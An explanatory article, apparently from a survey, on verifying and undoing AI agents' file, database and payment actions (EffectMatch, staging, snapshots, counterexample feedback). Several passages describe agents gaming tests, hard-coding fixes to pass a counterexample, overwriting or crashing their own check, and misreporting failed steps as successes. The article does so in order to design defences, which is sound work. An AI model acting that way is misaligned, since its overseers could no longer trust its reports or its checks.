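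The researchers planted every fault. They also tried EffectMatch with live agents in 108 runs on six tasks, and half of the runs didn't use it. The agents reached the right result every time, so EffectMatch had no mistakes to catch. It at first failed to save three of its 54 correct results, because the surrounding program didn't trigger the final check when the model finished. The runs show that EffectMatch rarely interferes with a correct run, but not how many of an agent's own mistakes it would stop.

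Zhang and colleagues also concede that an ordinary postcondition check inside the transaction would reject the extra write if the check had the same approved target and complete observations. In their ablations, the other parts of EffectMatch caught different faults, such as reuse of an old approval or a result swapped after the check. EffectMatch adds about one millisecond for the median business task and 15 milliseconds for the search for unobserved routes, far less than a call to a language model takes.

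### Why the agent supplies neither side of the comparison

If the agent derives the list of approved changes from its own script, the comparison tests the script against itself. For example, the faulty `-mtime +30` would leave the 30.5-day-old log out of both the script's changes and the list, so the two would match exactly despite the mistake.

The evidence must also come from a source other than the agent, because an agent that misread a failed `mkdir` as a success will report a folder that doesn't exist. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the task owner or application supplies the approved changes, a registered part of the database supplies the observations, and the runtime compares them and records the decision.

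One of their customer-support tasks shows how detailed the approved changes have to be. A customer's phone has been delivered but her phone case hasn't shipped, and she wants to cancel whatever she still can of the order. The approved changes cancel the case, leave the phone alone, and set a refund of 35 by split payment. When the researchers changed the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected the run. An approval to "cancel the order" with no further detail would have allowed the wrong refund.

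Writing such a list by hand takes too long to be worthwhile for many requests. For the logs, the fresh session described earlier can draft the list of files from the request and the user's answers, and the user can confirm it. The list also has to include any changes that the company's own rules trigger, or EffectMatch will reject correct payments.

### Undoing what a shell command did

An ordinary shell lacks most of what EffectMatch depends on. When script B deletes a file, the deletion takes effect at once. Nothing records which process made which change, and a command can send data over the network or write to any directory its user may write to. An operator can make a bad run recoverable in three ways.

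| Method | How it works | Suits | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging | the script works on a copy, and its changes reach the real system only after acceptance | files | effects outside the copy; changes that others make in the meantime |
| Transaction | the database holds the changes until a commit or rollback | database tables | everything outside that database |
| Compensation | a new action offsets one that has already happened | payments, emails, remote services | the earlier state, which it may not restore |

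*NaSh* (2025) proposes staging every shell command's changes, using the overlay file systems described earlier. Each command writes to a fresh layer, which the user then copies into the real file system or discards. If the user leaves many commands undecided, the system has to search many layers to find a file. *NaSh* therefore also describes the reverse arrangement, in which the command changes the real files and the layer keeps the old versions.

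*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) adds a rule that only the user, not the agent, can accept or drop the staged changes. The user can also leave them for later. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes separate branches of the file system in which an agent can try several ideas for a script side by side, with only one of the attempts accepted.

Whether to undo a script should depend on the postcondition, not the exit status. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that takes a snapshot before each command that could change something and restores it if the command's exit status isn't zero. Script B exits with zero, so unless a list of forbidden commands caught it, the system would discard the snapshot and the logs would be gone. A correct script that ends by searching for errors with `grep ERROR app.log` would lose its changes if the log contained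 no errors, because `grep` exits with 1 when it finds nothing.

Staging can't contain an effect that reaches outside the copy. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) runs each command in a container with the network switched off, holds back the output and reports the effects to an approver. The report includes any attempt to connect to another machine, with the destination and the files the process had read beforehand. The approver can therefore see a data transfer before it happens, but a command that needs the network can't do its job in the container. Long staging can also overwrite newer changes. If the application adds lines to a log while the script works on a copy, copying the staged version back will erase those lines, so the program that accepts the changes should first confirm that the real files haven't changed since staging began.

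For services that can't hold a change, EffectMatch applies its controls before sending the request. It builds the request itself from the approved changes, so the agent can't add a field, and attaches an idempotency key. Afterwards, it reads the state back. If the result is wrong, it stops the later steps but can't undo the change. A refund or correcting email is a new action with its own consequences, and Zhang and colleagues require new approval for it.

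An untested undo function isn't a reliable safeguard. The Antigravity user reports that "Undo" didn't restore the emptied files. For the logs, the simplest protection is still to keep the originals until the check has passed.

### Repairing a rejected script

Once the changes are undone, the agent can revise its script and try again. It needs to know what went wrong, and the most useful thing to return is a counterexample, a single case with the expected result and the actual one:

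```
Not achieved. All changes undone.
  file      d.log, last modified 30.5 days before the run
  expected  compressed
  found     unchanged
```

The message points to the faulty `-mtime +30` but leaves out the code of the check, because agents optimised against visible tests can pass them without doing the task. The agent could still exploit the counterexample by adding `gzip d.log` to its script, so the check should also run the repaired script on logs with other names and ages.

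Holding back the tests deprives the agent of useful examples. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, runnable examples helped the agent more than extra questions did. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent some examples at the start and keep others for the check.

Feedback can help an agent even when the checker doesn't know the right answer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes SilentGuard, which checks the results of tool calls. When a result fails a check that is reliable enough, SilentGuard withholds the doubtful values and tells the agent which values it couldn't verify and which other tool could redo the step. It estimates each check's reliability from past results. If a check held on $n$ results known to be good, its estimated false-alarm rate is $1/(n+2)$, or 10% after eight good results.

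A rejection may be wrong. Sion and April's most thorough verifier blocked correct programs in about half of the runs, so the agent should compare the counterexample with the request before it changes anything. If the agent thinks the check is wrong, it should tell the user and leave the check unchanged.

The number of rounds needs a limit, because each attempt is another chance for a wrong script to get through. Suppose the agent has misread the request, so that every script it writes is wrong, and the check detects a wrong script with probability $d$. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the check accepts one of $k$ attempts is

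$$1 - d^k.$$

With $d = 0.85$, that is 15% after one attempt, 39% after three and 80% after ten. Real attempts aren't independent, and the feedback may steer the agent towards errors the check misses or help it correct its mistake. Two or three rounds are enough to fix a slip such as a wrong option. If the same counterexample comes back after a repair, the agent has probably misunderstood something and should show the case to the user.

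The loop also depends on keeping the check out of the agent's reach. The Python log check shown earlier runs the agent's script under the same user account as the check, so the script could overwrite the file that contains the check. It is safer to run the script under a separate account, or in a container that can't access the check, the snapshot or the list of old logs. The program that runs the check should also treat a missing verdict as "cannot tell". Otherwise a script that crashes the check would count as a success.

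### How much checking a request needs

The effort spent on checking should depend mainly on how much damage a wrong run would do. If 10% of scripts are wrong and a check detects 85% of those, the check saves on average $0.1 \times 0.85 = 8.5\%$ of the time that would be lost to a wrong run. That is about five seconds if a mistake would waste one minute, and about 41 minutes if it would waste a day's work (480 minutes).

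| | Trivial | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "How big are the logs?" | "Compress the old logs" | "Delete the old logs" |
| Before the run | nothing | snapshot; keep the originals | the user approves the exact list of files |
| Verdict | read the output | check, then accept or undo | compare the planned deletions with the list before any takes effect |
| If the check can't tell | run the command again | look again, then undo | stop and ask |

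False alarms are easier to accept as the stakes rise. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) defends accepting more of them in checks that run before an action, since the agent can recover from a wrong refusal but may never notice silent damage. It also lets a check abstain when there is no exact standard to compare against, in which case the action goes ahead. That is sensible for an edit to a file under version control. If a check abstains before a deletion or a payment, the agent should ask the user and wait for an answer.

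Requests can be hard to sort into these columns. In Gupta's case, moving files destroyed nearly all of them, although a move seems reversible. `find` normally just lists files, but with `-delete` it deletes them. An agent should therefore judge the exact command it is about to run, and treat the command as irreversible if it isn't sure. Often it can change the command so that the user can undo it. For example, instead of deleting the old logs, a script can confirm that a holding folder exists and move them there for a week, though they will take up disk space during that time.
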